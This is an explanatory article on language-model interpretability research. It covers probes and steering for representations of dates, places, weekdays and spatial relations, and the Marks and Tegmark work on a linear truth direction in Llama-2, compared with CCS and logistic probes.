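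As the example shows, a curve could also explain why rank correlation rose faster than R² when Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes more principal components. The first component would put the years in order, and later ones would correct the spacing. But other causes are possible. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several components separated the types of entity in a list, which delays the improvement in R². The ridge penalty can also distort the scale without changing the order, as it did for the four novels. The faster rise in rank correlation is therefore compatible with a curve but isn't specific evidence for one.

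### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale.

A model could represent latitude with three reference points, at 40, 50 and 60 degrees, whose directions are at right angles to each other. A place at 44 degrees would then be 0.6 of the first point plus 0.4 of the second, or (0.6, 0.4, 0). A linear probe with the weights (40, 50, 60) computes 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44, and it is equally exact for every other latitude between 40 and 60. But from south to north, the activations run from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and then turn a sharp corner toward (0, 0, 1), so they don't lie on a straight line.

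A mesh resembles a model that stores only countries, except that its feature strengths change gradually. Milan and Palermo can therefore get different activations in a mesh, whereas a country feature is either on or off and would be the same for both.

The mesh also shows why shape matters for interventions. The point (0.5, 0, 0.5) is halfway between the activations for 40 and 60 degrees. The probe outputs 50 there, but real places at 50 degrees have the activation (0, 1, 0). Moving an activation along the straight line therefore produces one that no real place has, and the later layers may respond in ways that have little to do with latitude.

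Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to have more reference points, finer scales (such as the neighborhoods of a city) and more accurate placement, but did not test this. They suggested looking for the reference points with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector will correspond to one feature.

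### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one direction. To do this, they had to define when two directions belong to a single feature. In their definition, a feature assigns a list of numbers to each text in which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

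Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, which would count as two one-dimensional features. Their example of parts that never occur together is dog breeds, with a direction for each breed. Separate country features would be another example. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and most points have both coordinates away from zero. Real data never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how far a feature was from being reducible. They used the mutual information left between the two coordinates under the best rotation, and the largest share of points in a narrow band around a line.

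Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a score that combined the two measures. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, had circles for days and months. The researchers recognized fewer such features than they had expected, and they could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

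If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle, the best linear prediction of the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbors on the circle but far apart as numbers. A linear probe can predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle perfectly. As in Othello, a probe can fail with one set of labels even though the model has a representation that a probe with different labels would find.

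Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering all 49 combinations of weekday and duration and all 144 combinations for months. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts right. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. GPT-2 is therefore another example of a model that doesn't use a decodable quantity for a particular task, since it has the circles but can't do this arithmetic.

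For Llama 3 and Mistral, the experimenters intervened at the token that names the day or month. They reduced the activations to their top five principal components and fitted a linear probe from those to the points of a circle, (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day number k. They then moved the activation from, say, Monday's point to Thursday's, so that the model should answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that the rest of the activation could not supply the original day.

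At early layers, this edit shifted the scores of the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually did better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. In another test, Engels and colleagues placed the activation at many points inside and outside Mistral's circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the circle is a single two-dimensional representation. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" also landed between Monday and Tuesday, where no single weekday token lies.

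These results are stronger than any in the 2023 study of places, because the output changed to the specific answer that the new position implied. Modular arithmetic makes this possible because, like the rules of Othello, it determines the correct answer after every edit.

### Two meanings of "linear"

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single direction and that an activation is the sum of a few features. They reject only the first, so whether their circles count against the hypothesis depends on which claim "linear" refers to. After an earlier version of the paper started a debate over the word, they added a note explaining that the circles are linear in that each lies in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

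Researchers still use "linear representation hypothesis" in both senses. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines it as the claim that concepts are approximately linear directions, and calls the evidence for it overwhelming. Alexander Modell's *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (May 2026) uses it to mean only that a linear projection can recover the important features. Curves easily meet that condition, as the half circle shows. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of Llama-2 and still disagree about whether it represents time linearly.

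A third property, additivity, is easily confused with the other two. In an additive representation, the part of the activation for the year is added to the parts for everything else. A representation shaped like a circle or a bent sheet can also be additive. Modell's method assumes additivity and then estimates the shape.

### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe instead searches for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, and uses them to reconstruct the curve along which the activations lie.

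In the first stage, the candidate functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. If z is the year of a work and x its activation, the probe chooses the function f, the weights w and the constant b together, so as to minimize

Σ(f(z) − w·x − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)²dz

The sum runs over the works in the training data. The second term is the usual ridge penalty. The third penalizes functions that bend sharply, because a function with enough bends could fit noise. The function f must average zero and have an average square of one, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect but useless fit. The probe first finds the most predictable function, then the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For fixed penalties, the problem has an exact solution.

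The second stage finds where the model writes each function. For every f, a regression predicts the whole activation from f(z), and this gives a direction u. The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The two stages are needed because the directions for reading and writing a feature can differ, as they did for "cat" and "happy". On the half circle, the two functions would be combinations of cosine and sine, and φ would trace the arc.

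Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B with two of the 2023 lists, after filtering them to 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell used half of each list for training and the other half for testing. For places, the splines were functions of latitude and longitude together.

For time, the activations at layer 16 of 32 form a curve that bends through several dimensions. The function of the year that linear probes predict best is very close to the year itself, so the original probes had found the best single target. But linear probes can also predict other functions of the year, which they could not do if the dates lay on a straight line. When Modell rotated the top five functions so that each would be near zero over most of the range, they separated the decades only roughly, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on test works.

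For space, the shape is a bent sheet. Modell found a function of position that is more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stand out clearly from the rest. After the same kind of rotation, many of the top 32 functions are concentrated on single US states. This is close to what the mesh conjecture predicts, with states and decades as reference points. But the rotation favors functions that are near zero almost everywhere, so some concentration was expected. A set of plain yes/no features for states could also yield functions like these, and the smoothness penalty would blur their borders. The bent sheet does not settle whether Llama-2 has more than state features for US places.

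The method also assumes that the year is statistically independent of everything else in the activation. This is doubtful for popular culture, where genre and medium change with the decade, so a curve fitted to release years may partly reflect changes in genre, such as the shift from rock to hip-hop.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell put each of 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade, in a prompt that called for its release date. Modell then added 100φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, where z is a target year, and recorded the probability that the model would name a year within two years of z. Repeating this for 70 target years at each of the 32 layers gave 2,240 interventions per prompt.

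The probability rose above the baseline when Modell intervened in the early and middle layers. The effect was largest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. For targets outside the 1950s, the model still completed the prompt with a year about as often as before, so the edit did not simply break the model. These results are much broader evidence that the model uses its representation of dates than the 2023 study's, which came from one neuron and three works. But the edit worked much better for some target years than for others, and Modell claims only some success.

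The experiment did not compare steering along the fitted curve with steering along a straight line, so it shows that the curve affects the model's dates, but not that the curvature matters. Modell also did not steer places.

### Steering along a curve and along a line

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about each. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all problems with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Weekdays and months formed loops, and letters and ages formed open curves.

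They then compared distances between pairs of answers. Distance along the curve in the activations correlated more strongly with distance along the curve of output probabilities than straight-line distance between the activations did, as we would expect if the curve in the activations matters.

| Quantity | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
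| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Ages are the most similar of the four to historical dates, because they run in one direction without repeating, and the straight line does worst for ages.

In the steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points on the way from one answer to another. Along the curve, the model's probability moved steadily through the intermediate answers, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any weekday. This happens because the straight line leaves the circle on which the seven days lie. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday, for example, is less than a quarter of the radius from the center, where no real weekday lies.

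Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations mostly determine the next token. So a close match between the shape of the activations and the shape of the outputs is less surprising there than in the middle layers, where the probes for places and dates worked best.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a related failure with quantities a model has to infer. They gave a Llama-3.2 model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Linear classifiers identified a list's mean from nine options with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last.

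Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving its activations halfway along the straight line toward those for 700. The mean reached 500, but the spread of the predictions became much too large. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to its original value. Linear probes could read the mean almost perfectly, but a linear edit to the mean also changed the spread. The experiment covers only small models and sequences of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to ordinary language.

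*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points out a gap in this evidence. Steering along a fitted curve can show that a model uses the representation, but these studies did not compare different curves, so a slightly different one might have worked equally well. The studies do establish that a straight line is the wrong path for several ordered quantities. This gives good reason to expect the same of years, but it is still a conjecture for latitude and longitude.

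### Moving cities inside a model

Within months of the Llama-2 study, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) made the earliest attempt at the missing causal test for places in *More than Correlation*. They used two smaller models, Microsoft's DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. They ran the names of cities in 100 countries through the models and trained probes to predict each city's coordinates. Unlike in Llama-2, nonlinear probes were consistently more accurate than linear ones, and the gap was larger in GPT-Neo than in DeBERTa-v2.

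In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then adjusted the activations at an earlier layer in small steps to move the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates. This made the classifier more accurate, while steps in the opposite direction made it less accurate and random changes made no difference. The result shows that location information passes from the middle layers to the last one. It does not show that the model uses that information for its own predictions, because the experimenters trained the classifier themselves.

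They also moved Tokyo toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil went up, and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down. The change was too small to alter the answer, which was still Japan.

The second experiment, on GPT-Neo alone, did measure the model's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of", and the experimenters edited the activation of the city's last token at layer 12. After 80 steps toward the true coordinates, accuracy rose by only 0.0018, and the correct country's score rose by 0.0118 on average, which increases its odds by about 1%. After 80 steps away from them, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the score dropped by 9.25, which would divide the odds by about 10,000 if the other scores stayed the same.

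Chen and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates could not help it much. But the large drop could simply reflect general damage to the activation. Many steps that only increase the probe's error can move an activation far from anything the model normally produces, which would ruin almost any prediction. They report no control for this experiment that applies a random change of the same size. And because the task was to name a country, even a clear success would not have shown whether the model uses a map or a set of country features.

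These experiments do not test Ernest Davis's wager about the distances between cities. The methods of the newer steering studies are closer to what a test would need, but their subjects are not. Wurgaft and colleagues used a more recent model but did not test real places or historical dates. Modell steered real dates, but in Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

### Positions described in the prompt

A model can memorize where Tokyo is, but not where a cup is in a made-up scene. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). They recorded the activations of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on these descriptions.

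Linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly, but the relation is a word in the sentence, so a probe that merely detected the word "above" would do just as well. Comparing the directions for opposite relations is more informative, because they should point in opposite directions if the model has a spatial layout. At layer 24, on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After Tehenan and colleagues projected the directions onto three principal components, all three pairs scored above 0.97.

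They also tested whether the relations add up. If they do, the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" should point the same way as the direction for "above and to the right". For the two-dimensional descriptions, the two were an average of 67 degrees apart across the four diagonals in the full activations, and only 6 degrees apart after projection. For diagonals in three dimensions, the projected angles ranged from 4 to 34 degrees. The projection discards whatever the sentences do not share, such as their exact wording, so a large improvement is reasonable. But it also keeps only 3 of thousands of dimensions, chosen because the relations vary most along them. The evidence supports a small subspace with a roughly spatial layout, but does not show that this layout dominates how the model represents the sentence.

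In the causal test, the experimenters added the direction for one relation to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered a question about where an object was. They ran 100 trials for each relation and counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the added relation.

| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
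| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was harder because it is spread over several tokens. This cannot explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

The successful edits may also have a simpler explanation. They are made at the last token, just before the model chooses its answer, so the added direction may only make the word "above" more likely without changing any internal arrangement of objects. A test could rule this out by asking about something that follows from the object's new position, instead of the position itself. For example, if a description puts the cup below the table and the book below the cup, an edit that moves the cup above the table should make the model less certain that the book is below the table. Tehenan and colleagues did not run such a test, and they note that their experiments leave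 out movement and cover only a few relations in one type of model.

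## Truth as a direction: the Marks and Tegmark experiment

A model can retrieve a rough location from a place name alone, but truth is a property of whole statements, and two true statements may share almost no words. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 still separates true statements from false ones along a single direction, whether the statements are about cities, Spanish vocabulary or the sizes of numbers. They also shifted activations along the directions they found to see whether the model would then treat a false statement as true.

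### What counts as truth here

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the factuality of simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). This leaves out honesty, since someone who says "I like that plan" may be lying without getting any fact about the world wrong. It leaves out correct answers to questions, because "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement. It also leaves out compliance with instructions, as when a model told to answer incorrectly writes that Paris is in Egypt.

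The experiment uses easy statements because a probe can fail on a hard one simply when the model doesn't encode the relevant fact. But among easy statements, the true ones are also the widely believed ones, so no experiment on them alone can separate truth from common belief.

### Earlier probes for truth

Several groups had already trained probes to detect truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. When they asked one of the models directly whether sentences were true, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, it got only about 54% right. Their classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so its success doesn't show that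 the models represent truth as a direction. Later work also found that the classifier failed on sentences containing "not".

Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello study, also worked on *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The team gave the original LLaMA-7B questions that invite common misconceptions, each followed by a true or a false answer, and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

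Both methods need labels, which is a problem for learning what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need labels. CCS turns a yes/no question into two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". One version must be true and the other false, but no label marks which.

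The two versions also differ in an obvious way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and did the same for "No". A linear probe followed by the logistic function then converts each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

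[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is small when at least one probability is close to 0. These cases show that neither term is enough alone.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
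| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe can fully satisfy the first term by always outputting 0.5, or the second by labelling everything false. The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made half of the answers positive, and a logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. This is some evidence that the activations contained the right answers even when the output was wrong.

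The loss has two weaknesses. It stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so Burns and colleagues scored both labelings and kept the better one. More seriously, a probe can get a low loss by tracking any property, not only truth, that one version of each pair has and the other lacks. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent such property need not be knowledge. CCS also did much worse on GPT-J (61.7%), the only model tested with the same basic design as Llama.

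### The true/false datasets

Marks and Tegmark suspected that some of these probes had found features that only correlate with truth in the probes' training data. They therefore wrote sets of statements using one template per set. The statements vary little within a set but a great deal between sets.

| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
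| Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. (true) |
| Two cities, "and" | 1,500 | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. |
| Two cities, "or" | 1,500 | It is the case either that [statement 1] or that [statement 2]. |

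Marks and Tegmark also made negated versions of the city and Spanish sets by adding "not", and a control set of nonfactual text that ends in either a probable or an improbable token. For harder tests, they adapted three sets from other researchers, covering companies, common claims and general facts. Some of those statements are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

The templates make some shortcuts easy to foresee and remove. Many large cities are in China, so if the false countries had been drawn evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could score well by detecting that word. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country as often as it appears in the true statements. In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time.

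The number sets contain every ordered pair of different numbers between 51 and 99, excluding multiples of ten. Marks and Tegmark chose this range because the original LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers on an uneven scale, with one and ten much farther apart than fifty and sixty. If they had included small numbers, differences in size would have dominated the principal components.

### Replacing Chicago with Toronto

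A model produces an activation for every token of a statement at every layer, so the experimenters first had to find out where to look for a representation of truth. They used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Their prompt gave two labeled examples, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE), and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct continuation was "FALSE", but replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" made it "TRUE".

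Marks and Tegmark first ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved every activation. They then ran it on the Chicago prompt, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one from Toronto, and let the later layers continue from there. They recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token and repeated the run for other tokens and layers. If the difference rises sharply, the copied activation carries information that affects the model's answer. Copying activations from before the city's name would change nothing, because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

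In Llama-2-13B, the activations that mattered were in three places. Those at the city's name presumably encode which city it is. Those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since applying the model's final step directly to them gives tokens such as "true" and "TRUE". The rest were at the last token of the statement and the period after it.

Marks and Tegmark went on to study these end-of-statement activations. The position of these activations suggests that they hold information about the whole statement, and patching shows that the verdict depends on them. But patching replaces all 5,120 numbers at once, including anything else that differs between a sentence about Toronto and one about Chicago, so it can't show what information the verdict depends on. Marks and Tegmark treat the idea that these activations encode truth as a hypothesis to test in later experiments. Information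 also doesn't always collect at the period. In Llama-2-70B, it did for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

### True and false statements without labels

Next, Marks and Tegmark computed principal components, which require no labels. They used the activation after layer 15 of Llama-2-13B at the period ending each statement. They left out the examples and the words "This statement is:" so that the text wouldn't prompt the model to judge whether the statement was true. In the 13B and 70B models, the top two components of the curated sets separated true statements from false ones. When the last word's activation was used instead, the top components sometimes reflected the word itself, and all the statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

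The first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other sets, including those compiled by other researchers. This is harder to explain by chance than separation within a single set. However, the component failed in some cases, most clearly on statements containing "not".

An interactive companion page by Marks and Tegmark has similar plots for the original LLaMA-13B, in which other properties are also prominent. For the "larger than" statements, the second axis seems to follow the difference between the two numbers. True and false statements separated at least as clearly for close comparisons, such as sixty-one with sixty-two, as for easy ones. For the company statements, the top two components mostly reflect which of three templates a sentence follows. Truth is easy to find with principal components in the curated sets because Marks and Tegmark had removed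 most other variation, so the plots don't show that truth is among the most prominent features of ordinary text.

### Why logistic regression can miss the direction

The usual way to find a truth direction is to fit a logistic regression and take its weights. Marks and Tegmark point out that this can give the wrong direction even when no other feature in the data correlates with truth. If an unrelated feature, such as how famous the city is, has a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature, much as the probe for "cat" had to subtract "happy".

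If true and false activations are each normally distributed around their own average, with the same covariance matrix Σ, then logistic regression with enough data finds a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the truth direction. Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together, and multiplying by its inverse causes the tilt.

Take activations of two numbers, with true statements averaging (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so that truth lies along (1, 0). Let the unrelated feature vary along v = (0.6, 0.8) with a variance of 1, and add a little noise of variance 0.1 in every direction. The covariance is then

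Σ = 0.1·I + vvᵀ = [0.46, 0.48; 0.48, 0.74]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is 0.46 × 0.74 − 0.48² = 0.11, and multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (0.74, −0.48)/0.11. The logistic direction is therefore (0.74, −0.48), which is about 33 degrees from the truth direction. It is almost at right angles to v, because their dot product is only 0.74 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.06. With less background noise, the tilt would approach 37 degrees, where the unrelated feature cancels completely.

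The tilted direction classifies statements much better. Along (1, 0), the averages are 1 unit from the midpoint and the standard deviation is √0.46, or 0.68, so about 93% of statements fall on the correct side. Along (0.74, −0.48), the averages are only 0.74 from the midpoint, but the standard deviation is 0.29, so 99.5% of statements fall on the correct side.

Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, requires no fitting. Its direction is the average true activation minus the average false one:

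θ_mm = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In the example, θ_mm is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. The unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, so it cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, the probe can still use the tilted weights Σ⁻¹θ_mm, which is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis from 1936. For other kinds of statement, Marks and Tegmark used θ_mm itself, because the covariance of statements about cities may not apply to statements about Spanish words.

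Researchers who decode brain activity face the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise that the source shares with others. The remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying (0.74, −0.48) by the covariance matrix Σ gives (0.11, 0), which points along the truth direction.

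The mass-mean probe can also err when an unrelated feature correlates with truth in the training data. If true statements had 0.5 more of the unrelated feature than false ones on average, the difference between the means would become (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4), which is about 10 degrees from the truth direction. This plausibly happens with the number statements. A statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is usually true, so the size of the first number correlates with truth. The correlation is reversed in the "smaller than" statements, so training on both sets together should cancel it.

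### Classifying and steering need different directions

The tilt matters for steering. In the example, adding (2, 0) turns the average false activation into the average true one. An edit along the logistic direction that raises the logistic probe's score by the same amount adds (1.41, −0.91) instead. If a later layer reads truth along (1, 0), this edit has only 70% of the intended effect. If the later layer cancels the unrelated feature, as the logistic probe does, the edit has its full effect on truth, but it has also lowered the unrelated feature by 1.14, more than its standard deviation, so the activation now represents the city as obscure.

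The best probe for detecting a feature may therefore be a poor tool for changing it. If steering along a direction found by logistic regression has little effect, the model may still use the feature, because the experimenter may have steered in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues had already seen a similar difference in LLaMA-7B. They shifted the outputs of the attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones, then scored the model's answers on whether they were both truthful and informative.

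| Direction of the shift | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No shift | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| CCS | 33.4 |
| Logistic probe's weights | 34.8 |
| True average minus false average | 42.3 |

Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the shift separately for each direction, so a larger shift alone does not explain the advantage of the difference in averages. They found the directions and tested them on separate questions from the same collection. Marks and Tegmark set a harder test by learning the direction from one kind of statement and steering with it on another.

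### From numbers to Spanish words

Before steering the model, Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes could classify unfamiliar kinds of statement. They trained logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes on the same data, pairing opposite statements for CCS, and tested them on the other datasets.

Probes trained on the two number sets together were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, with all three probing methods and in both the 13B and 70B models. A probe that had learned only about number words could not tell whether "silla" means "neighbor", so the two kinds of statement must share some property that the probe detects. Truth is the obvious candidate, but the probability of the text could be another.

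Training on statements together with their opposites improved the average accuracy on other datasets. With the cities data, most of the gain came from Spanish statements with "not", which is unsurprising because the added training data contain that word. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped, although neither resembles the rest of the data. This fits the explanation that opposites cancel features that correlate with truth in only one of the two sets.

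The three methods were about equally accurate on the larger models. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) later compared them on Llama-3-8B by training on five of six topics and testing on the sixth. Logistic regression reached 94.6%, the mass-mean probe 92.2% and CCS 84.8%, with CCS varying by several points between runs. So choosing the mass-mean direction over logistic regression loses little accuracy.

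### Turning false statements into true ones

For the interventions, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with two labeled Spanish translations, one false and one true, followed by a third translation and "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to each of the end-of-statement activations that patching had identified if the third translation was false, and subtracted it if the translation was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements in the probe's training data would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

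They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. For edits that should make false statements look true,

NIE = (D for false statements with the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.5. The NIE is then 1.1/1.4, or 0.79, so the edit closes 79% of the gap. An NIE of 0 means the edit has no effect. At 1, the model labels the edited false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, and the NIE can be slightly above 1 if it labels them more confidently. In the opposite experiment, true and false swap places in the formula.

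The table gives the NIE for both directions of the edit. None of these probes had any Spanish translations in its training data.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
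| Cities, with and without "not" | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In Llama-2-13B, a mass-mean direction learned only from statements about the locations of cities closes 77% of the gap between false and true Spanish translations when moving from false to true, and 90% when moving from true to false. The logistic direction learned from the same statements closes 13% and 19%, although the two probes classify Spanish translations about equally well. CCS results in the same model range from 8% to 73%.

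The methods differ mainly in the 13B model. In the 70B model, the mass-mean direction is only moderately better at making false statements look true, and all the methods work almost completely at making true statements look false. In the worked example, a tilt of 33 degrees reduces the effect by at most 30%, so if the tilt explains the 13B results, it must be much larger there. A larger tilt is plausible because the city data provide about 1,200 training statements for 5,120 weights, so many directions separate true from false statements perfectly. Logistic regression then tends toward the direction with the widest margin between the two classes, which may depend on accidental features of individual statements.

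Making a true statement look false is also easier than the reverse in all but one of the table's comparisons. Damage may explain part of this difference, since an edit that garbles the meaning of "carne" would also make its translation look wrong. Testing a random direction of the same length would have shown how much damage contributes, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Edits that make the model accept a false translation are better evidence because damage is less likely to explain them.

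The experiment also avoids a problem with the edits to "above" and "below" in Llama-3.2, which may only have made a particular word more likely. Marks and Tegmark made their edits at the end of the statement, before the prompt asks for a verdict, and took the directions from sentences that contain neither "TRUE" nor "FALSE". But they measured only the model's verdict. If the model had really come to treat "silla" as the word for a neighbor, it should also translate a sentence containing "silla" that way, and they did not test any such consequence.

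### Puzzles and limits

Some results puzzled Marks and Tegmark. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but it made the edits to the 13B model much weaker, with the mass-mean NIE for false statements falling from 0.71 to 0.26. If both measures reflected how close a probe is to a single truth direction, they should have improved together. In the 70B model, the mass-mean probe trained on city statements with and without "not" classified other datasets poorly, though edits made with it were among the most effective.

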